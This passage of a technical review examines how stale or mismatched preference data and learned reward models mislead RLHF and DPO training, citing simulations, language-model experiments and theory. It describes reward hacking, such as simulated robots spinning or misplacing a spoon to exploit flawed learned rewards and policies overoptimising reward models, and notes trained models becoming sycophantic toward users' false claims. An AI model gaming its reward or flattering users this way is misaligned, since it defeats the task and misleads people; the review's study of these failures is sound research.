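No other developer appears to have published a test with several reward models and several batches, but OpenAI's summarisation work contains a smaller one. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers on pairs of summaries from three models. It agreed on 70.8% of pairs from the smaller supervised model, 69.7% from the larger one and 62.3% from the final preference-tuned policy, whose summaries were not in the reward model's training data. Agreement between labelers fell by a similar amount on that policy's summaries, so the reward model was still about as good as a second labeler. The drop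 probably reflects pairs that were harder to judge. This result is the opposite of Meta's, perhaps because the task and the source of the posts stayed the same.

Reward models can also fail on another developer's data when nothing has changed over time. Touvron and colleagues tested a public Open Assistant reward model on Meta's helpfulness pairs for Llama 2. It scored 53.8%, compared with 67.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 71.7% on OpenAI's summaries. Near-chance accuracy on unfamiliar data is evidently common, which is another reason not to read Meta's low scores as a sign that the policy improved.

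Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark scores can mislead if the policy's answers differ from those in the benchmark. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several answers, but did worse when used for reinforcement learning. These reward models were built from a different model than the policy or trained on unfamiliar prompts.

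*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives an example from training without human labels, where a model's most common answer is treated as the correct one. Outdated labels were right on 33% of prompts and labels from the current policy on 35%, but the outdated labels delivered only 63% of the useful part of the training update, compared with 98% for current ones. Testing old labels or reward models only for accuracy could therefore miss much of the harm they do.

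Some rewards do stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a judge that directly estimates the probability that an answer is correct, instead of scoring a stand-in for correctness. The researchers compared these estimates with an answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy gave during training. The gap between reward and correctness stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

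## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

Meta could check its old reward models only against labels, so it could tell that a model had failed but not why. In a simulation, researchers choose the true reward or use a large reward model in its place. They generate preference labels from this reward, hide it during training, and then use it to score what the policy does. Because the reward stays fixed, a change in the labelers can't explain the results.

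### Robots that learned to flail

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* covers three simulated tasks: moving a jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 recorded attempts of very uneven quality. They paired every attempt with every other, making 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to pick the better attempt in each. They then trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these pairs, and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

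| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failed policy higher than the successful one, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in how well the policy had optimised it.

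The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Its reward network received joint speed as an input. Joint speed is not part of the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the recordings, so the network learned to give a small bonus for speed. The bonus did little harm at the speeds common in the recordings. But a spinning arm reaches speeds that hardly occurred in them, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed everything else in the learned reward. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs.

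Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because it had misused a relevant one. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so "further towards the head is better" predicted the labels about as well as "closer to the mouth is better". The first rule is correct only until the spoon reaches the mouth. The robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

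Two other experiments varied what the reward network could detect. In the feeding task, the researchers hid the food's location. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so only the reward network needed it. In the scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target at a new spot without too much force. The reward network had all the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them. When the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply. Both results support the condition that a misleading attribute must be easier to detect than quality.

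Training on 52,326 pairs from the same source instead of 780 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. A fourth task, making a simulated two-legged animal called HalfCheetah run, was a partial exception. With the two larger datasets, the expert scored about as high as the new policy or higher under the learned reward. The researchers attributed this to the simplicity of the true reward, which is essentially forward speed, an input the network received directly.

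These failures are closer to overoptimisation than to stale preferences. They happened because the robots found behaviour that the recordings barely covered, where a rule that had worked stopped working, not because the robots got better at the task.

### Fifty rounds of fresh labels

An obvious remedy is to label what the failed policy does, and the researchers tested this in an appendix to the same paper. In each round, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and added the new pairs to the old. They then continued training both the reward network and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward network made very few errors on test pairs, but the policy still scored poorly on both the true reward and success rate.

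A shortage of new labels is an unlikely explanation. The new pairs would have outnumbered the original ones by at least three to one, whichever of the paper's three datasets the run started from. But most of the new pairs compared a new attempt with an old recording. With 324 recordings, each round would add 3,240 such pairs and only 45 that compared two new attempts. A policy improves by learning which of its own attempts was better, and few of the labels showed that directly.

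The procedure may also have made recovery harder. Each round briefly updated the existing reward network and policy instead of restarting them, so the policy had to unlearn bad behaviour it had already learned. OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project, by contrast, retrained its reward model from scratch every time. The appendix describes only a preliminary check of refreshing, which can't separate these explanations. It does show that low error on test pairs doesn't prove that fresh labels have fixed the reward.

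### When fresh data becomes narrow

New samples come from the latest policy, so they contain less bad behaviour as the policy improves. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied how this affects the learned reward. One agent, the *sampler*, trained on the reward while it was being learned and supplied the behaviour for new comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward and used it to train a second agent, the *relearner*, from random initial settings.

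In HalfCheetah, they gave the sampler between 1 and 8 million steps of practice without changing the number of comparisons. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. More practice made the samplers better but the relearners worse.

The comparisons from two example runs suggest a reason. With 1 million steps, they ranged from poor to good running, but with 8 million, most showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward network fitted the good behaviour too closely and had too few examples of the transition from bad to good, which an untrained agent needs. *Causal Confusion* had found this task's true reward comparatively easy to learn because it is simple, so a simple reward doesn't protect against narrow data.

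The arithmetic of sampling explains how quickly a dataset can narrow. If a policy makes some mistake in a share $b$ of its answers, the chance that a pair sets a flawed answer against a sound one is $2b(1-b)$. Out of 10,000 pairs, that gives:

| Share of answers with the mistake | Pairs that contrast it with a sound answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 0.1% | 20 |

A reward model could get all 20 of the last group wrong and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. This does little harm while the policy avoids the mistake, but it matters if developers restart from an earlier model that still makes it, as Meta did with each version of Llama 2. The effect should be milder for language models than for HalfCheetah, because a restarted language model already writes sensible text, while a HalfCheetah relearner begins with random movements. Keeping the older batches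 would also supply the missing contrasts.

A second experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward by staying in the inner one. The sampler rarely left that room, so few comparisons covered the outer room. As a result, a single reward network sometimes gave squares in the outer room very high scores by accident, and some relearners then earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

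Averaging works here because the networks make different errors where they have no data. It wouldn't remove an error that comes from the data, since five reward models fitted to the early copying pairs would all learn much the same bonus for copying. The researchers also found that extra practice for the sampler did not significantly increase relearning failures in their grid experiments, so the HalfCheetah result may not hold in every environment.

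### Four rounds with a reward model as the judge

Simulations with language models need a substitute for human judgement. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the large reward model picked the better answer to each. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from these choices, and the policy was then trained against it. The researchers ran four rounds and repeated most settings eight times.

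They compared training the reward model on pairs from the latest round only, on an equally large sample drawn from all rounds, and on all the pairs pooled together. They restarted the policy from the same initial model each time. Pooling was clearly best, particularly when the policy had moved a moderate distance from the initial model. The sample from all rounds came second, slightly ahead of the latest round alone.

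All three did much better than a single round. After one round, the judge's score dropped below zero once the KL divergence from the initial model passed about 200, while after four rounds it stayed positive. The reward model trained only on the latest round had no more pairs than the first-round model, so its advantage must come from which answers it was trained on, not how many. But this setting had only four repetitions, and the fresh answers may have helped mainly by including odd answers that the previous reward model had overrated.

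The mixed sample is the best test of whether old pairs do harm. Replacing some of the latest pairs with old ones made the policy slightly better. If the reward model had been learning outdated rules from the old pairs, the policy should have become worse. Pooling the pairs from all rounds improved the policy more, most likely because by the fourth round the reward model had four times as many pairs to train on.

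But old preferences were unlikely to become misleading under this design. Training restarted from the same small model every round, so the policy could improve only as much as one round allowed. It never made the kind of advance, such as learning to paraphrase accurately, that would reverse the link between an attribute and quality.

The judge's score rose every round, but for most methods it rose little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. One reason for the smaller gains is that the small reward model's scores had moved closer to the judge's, which left less to correct. The model's size probably also limited it, because reward models with 160 million parameters did better throughout.

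Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, which avoids retraining on an ever larger pool of data. With small reward models, averaging their scores was no better than using only the newest model. With larger ones, using either the average or the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Fresh data did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When the policy continued from its previous state instead of restarting, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The same kind of data produced steady improvement when the policy restarted. The researchers attribute the difference to answers that had become too uniform for further training to change much. This makes it more plausible that the robots in the 50-round experiment failed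 partly because their policy never restarted.

Repeated rounds may not converge, either. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if refitting it to the answers of the policy trained on it would leave it unchanged. A theorem guarantees that repeated refitting will reach such a point, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition. Suppose a policy divides its answers equally between two styles and $\beta = 0.05$. By the formula for the best policy, a bonus of +0.1 for one style raises its share to 88% and a bonus of −0.1 lowers it to 12%, so a slight correction to the reward can overshoot.

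### Why the fitted reward depends on the generating model

Wolf and colleagues found that fresh pairs taught a better reward than the same number of old ones. Part of the reason follows from the loss that reward models minimise. Suppose people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, and the reward model predicts $\hat p = \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. The average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log \hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

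The first term, $H(p)$, measures how much people disagree, and no reward model can reduce it. The second measures the model's error and is zero only if $\hat p = p$. When a policy $\pi$ generates both answers, training therefore minimises

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

If a reward model can match people's choices on every pair, every term is zero and the frequencies $\pi(y)\pi(y')$ don't matter. Otherwise, the loss is lowest when the model's errors fall on pairs that $\pi$ rarely produces. A new policy changes which pairs are rare, so the old reward model's errors may then fall on common answers. Even unlimited labels on pairs from the old policy would not move those errors.

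Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that only chooses two numbers. The true reward has many peaks and dips, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too small to reproduce them all. The reward model ranked the first policy's choices well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward improved at first and then declined.

A bigger network would solve that problem but not a related one, because some preferences can't be expressed as a single score per answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the best-fitting scores have to reproduce each answer's average win rate against the generating policy:

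$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's preferences exactly, the same scores satisfy this equation for every policy. Otherwise the scores depend on $\pi$.

Take three invented answers. People choose A over C 90% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and B over A 60% of the time. No scores can fit all three figures, because the first two imply that A would beat B 79% of the time. If A and B are always equally common, the best scores depend on how often the policy produces C:

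| Share of answers that are C | A's lead over B in score | Predicted chance that A beats B | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.81 | 69% | 40% |
| 2% | −0.38 | 41% | 40% |

Suppose C is a clumsy answer that early models often gave. The early scores rank A above B because people prefer A to C more often than they prefer B to C. Once the policy stops giving clumsy answers, the correct scores rank B above A, so the old scores are misleading. This can happen even if every label is sound, labels are unlimited, people's preferences never change and the reward model overlooks no feature of the answers.

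A pairwise preference model, which compares two answers directly, could learn all three percentages from either policy's answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that developers could therefore keep updating such a model with new data each round, whereas they would have to retrain a reward model completely. With limited data, though, a pairwise model will be least accurate on pairs that the old policy seldom produced.

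Training still requires one number per answer. As that number, the paper's method uses the probability that the answer beats one from an opponent, such as a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, A beats a random answer from the early mix 81% of the time, and B 67%. Against the late mix, A wins 46% of the time and B 55%, so the ranking changes with the opponent, without any new labels.

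### Giving old pairs new weights

Developers who want to keep an ordinary reward model can instead change how much each old pair counts. If the old policy $\pi_1$ generated the pairs and the current policy is $\pi_i$, Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is *importance weighting*, a standard method in statistics. A pair that the current policy would produce five times as often as the old policy did counts five times as much, so the weighted average loss over old pairs estimates the loss over new ones. The probability of the label cancels out of the weight because people's preference between two given answers hasn't changed.

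In the copying example, the early model's paraphrases were accurate 20% of the time and the late model's 95% of the time. If accurate paraphrases from the two models are otherwise alike, the weights are:

| Early pairs containing | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate paraphrase | 2,000 | 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 | 9,500 |
| An inaccurate paraphrase | 8,000 | 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625 | 500 |

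Copies win 31.9% of the weighted comparisons, exactly as in the late data, and the bonus for copying changes from +1.58 to −0.76. The reward model still can't distinguish accurate paraphrases from inaccurate ones. The late policy supplies that information by giving inaccurate paraphrases a low probability.

Weighting reduces precision. By the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 10,000 weighted pairs are only as informative as about 2,200 ordinary ones. If just one early paraphrase in 1,000 had been accurate, ten pairs would carry 95% of the weight, and the dataset would be as informative as about 11 pairs. If the early model had never written an accurate paraphrase, the dataset would contain none to weight. The method's mathematical condition would still be met, because a language model in principle gives every possible answer some probability, including answers that were never sampled.

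Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the error that reflects the same problem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted reward model's loss on the current policy's answers exceeds the lowest achievable loss by no more than

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is relative to the amount of data. The second term is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, so multiplying $W$ by ten requires 100 times as many pairs to keep that term the same.

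Weights for real answers can be enormous, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more probable than the old policy did, the answer's ratio is about 13,800. For a pair of such answers, the weight is about 190 million.

In the two-number task, the researchers used the weights unaltered. They refitted the reward model after every 200,000 samples, and the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds. For language models, they had to limit the weights. They used a version of the ratio that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight was 1.002. Even a pair 190 million times less likely under the current policy than under the old one would have a weight of 0.98, so the language-model experiments tested nearly equal weights.

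The method still improved the policies. A reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human judges in comparing the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. A policy with 1 billion parameters won 62.9% of these comparisons after ordinary training and 73.6% after three rounds with refitted reward models, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the labels and judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Two models trained as chatbots gained less, about three percentage points each. Later rounds added less, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. In a single longer run, the fourth round raised the win rate by 2.7 points and the fifth by 0.5.

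Much of the improvement probably came from another change. As well as refitting the reward model, the researchers measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further. In a single run of each variant, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the penalty's reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain came without a new reward model. The remaining four points could come from the weights or from training the reward model again. The ablations don't include a run with equal weights, which would separate the two.

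The method also needs the old model's probability for every stored answer. Developers can compute this for their own data if they have kept the old model, but they usually can't for public datasets that pool answers from many models. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* avoids both old probabilities and new labels by assuming that the newer policy's answer is better than the older one's, except where the current reward model scores the older answer much higher. That assumption fails when training has made the policy worse in a way that the reward model can't detect.

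## Training on old pairs and on fresh pairs

In simulations, the true preference is known, but the models are small and the judges are artificial. Other experiments train ordinary language models on standard data and vary which model wrote the answers, while keeping the prompts and training method roughly the same. These experiments can show whether a policy learns more from its own recent answers than from another model's old ones. But fresh pairs can work better for several reasons, most of which would apply even if the policy had learned nothing false from the old pairs.

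### The 2024 case for fresh samples

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, had a language model label new answers while DPO and similar methods were running. In human evaluations on several tasks, they found that this beat both the same methods with static pairs and RLHF with a separate reward model. The answers and labels were both new, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

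In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of fresh samples from the effect of new preference information. They fitted a reward model to old pairs and used it to score new samples from the policy, so the fresh data contained no new information about what people prefer. They then varied how many answers the policy generated before each round of updates. Smaller batches meant more frequent sampling, which kept the data closer to the current policy.

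In some of their tasks, the true reward depended only on length. When the best answer was the shortest possible one, which the starting model rarely wrote, small batches led to faster progress and a better policy. When the best answer was of average length, about 203 tokens, batch size hardly mattered. Small batches also did better when a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary instructions, with a larger reward model in place of people.

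Fresh samples therefore helped most when good answers were rare under the starting model and the policy had to change a lot. They can't have corrected a misleading preference, because if the reward model had learned from the old pairs to favour copying, it would have favoured copying in the new samples too.

### What DPO moves when another model wrote the answers

DPO on static pairs has a further problem, which a simplified policy makes visible. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number $z_y$ for each possible answer, and the answer's probability is proportional to $e^{z_y}$. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through

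$$\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x) = z_w - z_l$$

Training raises $z_w$ and lowers $z_l$, and doesn't change any other number. So if the policy never writes either stored answer, training doesn't change the relative frequencies of the answers it does write.

The loss can nevertheless fall a long way. Suppose the winner in a stored pair is 100 tokens long and the policy gives it an average probability of one half per token, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for the whole answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO can raise the predicted chance that the winner is preferred from 50% to 88% by making the winner 22,000 times as likely and the loser 22,000 times less likely. The winner's probability is then about $2 \times 10^{-26}$, still too low for the policy ever to produce it in practice.

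Real language models share their parameters across all answers, so training on a stored pair changes what the policy writes, but the loss doesn't directly control how. Tajwar and colleagues tracked the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers during training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, both fell, and the lost probability went to answers outside the pairs, which could be better or worse. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, preferred answers became more likely and rejected ones less likely. The researchers think this is partly because UltraFeedback often pairs answers from models of unequal ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are easier to tell apart.

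*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a related weakness in methods like DPO. These methods are supposed to keep the policy near its reference model, but they do so only through the stored answers, and this restraint is weak once the policy has moved far away. To address this, the paper reweights the old pairs, as Ackermann and colleagues did for reward models.

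Fresh pairs avoid the problem because DPO then adjusts the probabilities of answers the policy actually gives. In the length tasks with a distant target, DPO on freshly sampled pairs beat both static DPO and reinforcement learning.

Updating the reference model between rounds while keeping the same pairs is not a substitute for fresh pairs. Each update resets the log-ratios in the loss to zero, so the old pairs push the policy in the same direction again, amplifying whatever preferences they encode. In the copying example, one round on the early pairs raised the share of copies from 10% to 72%. A second round on the same pairs, measured from the new policy, would raise it to 98%. Updating the reference model helped in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, presumably because their learned reward was mostly sound.

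### One judge for old and new answers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most informative comparison of static and fresh pairs for DPO in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They took prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, sampled new answers to the same prompts from each policy, and had one reward model, PairRM, label both sets. Differences in the labelers or their instructions therefore can't explain the results.

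They trained five models for two rounds, with static or fresh pairs in each. The scores are win rates against a fixed set of reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, with a correction for length:

| Policy | Before | Static | Fresh | Static, then static | Static, then fresh | Fresh, then static | Fresh, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
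| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Llama 3, which Meta had already tuned extensively, gained more from fresh pairs every time. Zephyr, which had learned only by imitation, gained more than twice as much from static pairs as from fresh ones in the first round, and then four times as much from fresh pairs as from static ones. The other three did better with static pairs throughout, although many of those gaps are only a point or two and could be noise.

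Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the policy has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely produces answers the judge would rate highly. Comparing its own answers therefore teaches it little, and it needs a diverse set of answers from other sources. Once it regularly produces good answers, it learns more from comparing high-quality answers, including its own.

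To find out which stage a policy had reached, the researchers had PairRM compare its answers with the static ones. Llama 3's answers won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After one round of training on static pairs, Zephyr's won 66%. The rule "use fresh pairs if the policy's answers win more than half the comparisons" picked the better source in 14 of the 15 choices in the table, failing only for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh pairs.

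The rule could simply mean that better answers make better training data, so the researchers tested that on Zephyr with a third set of pairs. Llama 3 wrote the answers, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied:

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, after static pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

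In the first round, the better answers helped less than half as much as the more varied ones, which supports the researchers' account. The second round also separates the benefit of using newer answers from the benefit of using the policy's own. Replacing UltraFeedback's answers with Llama 3's added 5.6 points, and replacing those with Zephyr's own added another 3.9, so more than half of the advantage of on-policy data didn't depend on its being on-policy.

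These results are some of the most direct evidence on whether UltraFeedback has become less useful as models have improved. For Llama 3 it was much less useful than fresh pairs, since two rounds of training on it added 3.2 points, while two rounds on fresh pairs added 19.9. That doesn't mean its preferences are harmful. If they misled strong policies, Llama 3's score should have fallen, but it rose slightly. The only model whose score fell after one round on the static pairs was Pythia, the weakest.

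The answer lengths hint at a further effect. After the first static round, Llama 3's average answer shrank from 1,924 to 1,605 characters, and its win rate without the length correction fell from 24.5% to 22.9%. Zephyr's average answer grew from 824 to 1,903 characters on the same pairs. Training on the same old dataset therefore brought the two models' answers closer in length. Whether Llama 3's shorter answers were worse depends on how much one trusts the length correction.

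The judge may also have affected the comparison. PairRM labelled answers from five unrelated models and can't have suited them all equally well, given the mismatch between reward model and policy that *RewardBench 2* reported. Phi-2 may have done worse with fresh pairs because PairRM was bad at choosing between two poor Phi-2 answers, and a better judge might have made the same samples useful. Fresh pairs also didn't help with every training method. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another way to train on pairs, Llama 3's score collapsed to 12.7 after a static round followed by a fresh one.

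### Pairs from weak models that improve a stronger one

Old pairs can still help a policy that already writes better answers than either answer in the pair, as the results in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) show. Their hypothesis is that the policy can learn from the difference between the two answers, the *delta*.

They first removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining preferred answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the pairs containing those same answers raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

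They then built a full training set without a judge. A small model wrote every preferred answer, and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, an open training project whose own preference data used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Pairs used to train the policy | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Policy's score after DPO |
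|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various larger models | 63.0 |

The best small model was about as good as the policy, so Qwen 2.5 1.5B is the better test of learning from weak answers. It scored 11.4 points below the policy, yet training on its answers still improved the policy by 2.1 points. About a third of the gain in the best run came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers, but accuracy on a set of maths problems also rose, from 31.2% to 42.6%.

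The quality gap between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the preferred answer. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The policy's gains grew with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Labelling the larger model's answer as preferred matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time.

Both pairings that made the policy worse used strong models, Qwen 72B over 32B and Qwen 72B over 14B. Preferred and rejected answers both became less likely during this training. The researchers suspect that the policy was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own. The harm in these experiments thus came from pairs that were too good for the policy, the opposite of what one would expect if weak generating models were the main danger.

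### When the contrast points the wrong way

A pair generated by a weaker model is useful to a stronger policy if the difference between the winner and the loser would also improve the stronger policy's answers. Two paraphrases that differ only in accuracy meet this condition at any stage of training. If the winner is an accurate copy and the loser is an inaccurate paraphrase, they differ in both accuracy and copying, and a policy that learns from the difference in copying will copy more.

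Geng and colleagues show how far a policy can follow a contrast. They counted the section headings in bold type that Llama 3.2 3B put in its answers, 5.9 on average, and trained it on answers with two or three:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

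After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model made nearly every word a heading. The researchers counted this as a success because they had defined more headings as better, but it also shows a risk of training on old pairs. Even if three headings really are better than two, a policy that learns this from correct labels can still add far too many, because no pair shows where the benefit ends.

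They also prove a condition for success in a much simpler setting, classifiers that separate two classes of points with a flat boundary. Each classifier is a vector, and the smaller its angle to the ideal vector, the higher its accuracy. Training a student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves it, on average, in the direction of the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker's. Because the stronger teacher is closer to the ideal, this direction points partly towards the ideal, even if the student is already better than both teachers.

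The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. It does harm if it pushes the student further in the direction in which the student already errs. Rearranged, the condition for improvement is

$$u < (\cos\varphi_c - \cos\varphi_r)\,\tan\varphi_0$$

$\varphi_c$, $\varphi_r$ and $\varphi_0$ are the angles between the ideal and the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student, respectively. The term $u$ measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's error.

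Suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. A student with 80% accuracy improves as long as $u$ is below 0.20. Once the student reaches 95%, the limit falls to 0.044. If $u$ were 0.1 in both cases, the same pairs with the same labels would help the weaker student and make the stronger one worse. Pairs can therefore go stale as the student improves, even if nobody's preferences change.

A similar problem can arise with the length of a language model's answers. Pairs in which the better answer is also longer would help a policy whose answers are too short. If the policy later starts padding its answers, training on the same pairs makes the padding worse.

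Geng and colleagues expect such overlap to be rare, because errors in random directions rarely align when there are many dimensions. With teachers drawn at random and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the 80% student. Assuming random errors is optimistic, though, because language models learn from similar text and often from one another's answers. A student and its teachers may well share a bias toward long or confidently worded answers.

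### What else separates two generating models

A major open release soon used the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further imitation of answers from Qwen3 32B made its reasoning model worse, but DPO improved the model when those answers were paired with worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. This confirms that a contrast can be useful when imitation no longer is, but it doesn't repeat the result with weak pairs, because Qwen3 32B is not a weak model.

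The two models in a fixed generating pair also differ in ways unrelated to quality. In the Olmo 3 data, one such difference was how often they gave in to users who objected. Blank and colleagues studied its effect with 15 new pairs of generating models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. Training only to imitate the preferred answers raised that rate less than half as much as DPO did.

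The individual choices in those data were mostly sensible. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer won 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely associated with the trait made little difference, so a few bad examples did not cause it. Checking or cleaning labels would therefore not have solved the problem.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much such differences reveal. If the preferred answers come from one model and the rejected answers from another, and the two show some attribute at rates $p_c$ and $p_r$, a rule that looks only at the attribute picks the winner with probability

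$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bold type alone predicts 75% of the labels. More pairs from the same two models won't change that. Even when the overall rates match, bold type can still predict the winner within each subject, because one model may use it more than the other for maths and less for code.

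Their experiments used the prompts from a preference dataset made for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with newly generated answers. In the original data, many models generated the answers and a language model judged them. In the new data, the preferred answer always came from the larger of two models. With Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, length barely predicted which answer was preferred, but on maths problems a simple classifier that saw only formatting still ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so every time.

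Regenerating the answers made the dataset worse. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from training on the original answer pairs and lost 0.1 from training on the new ones, averaged over several pairs of generating models.

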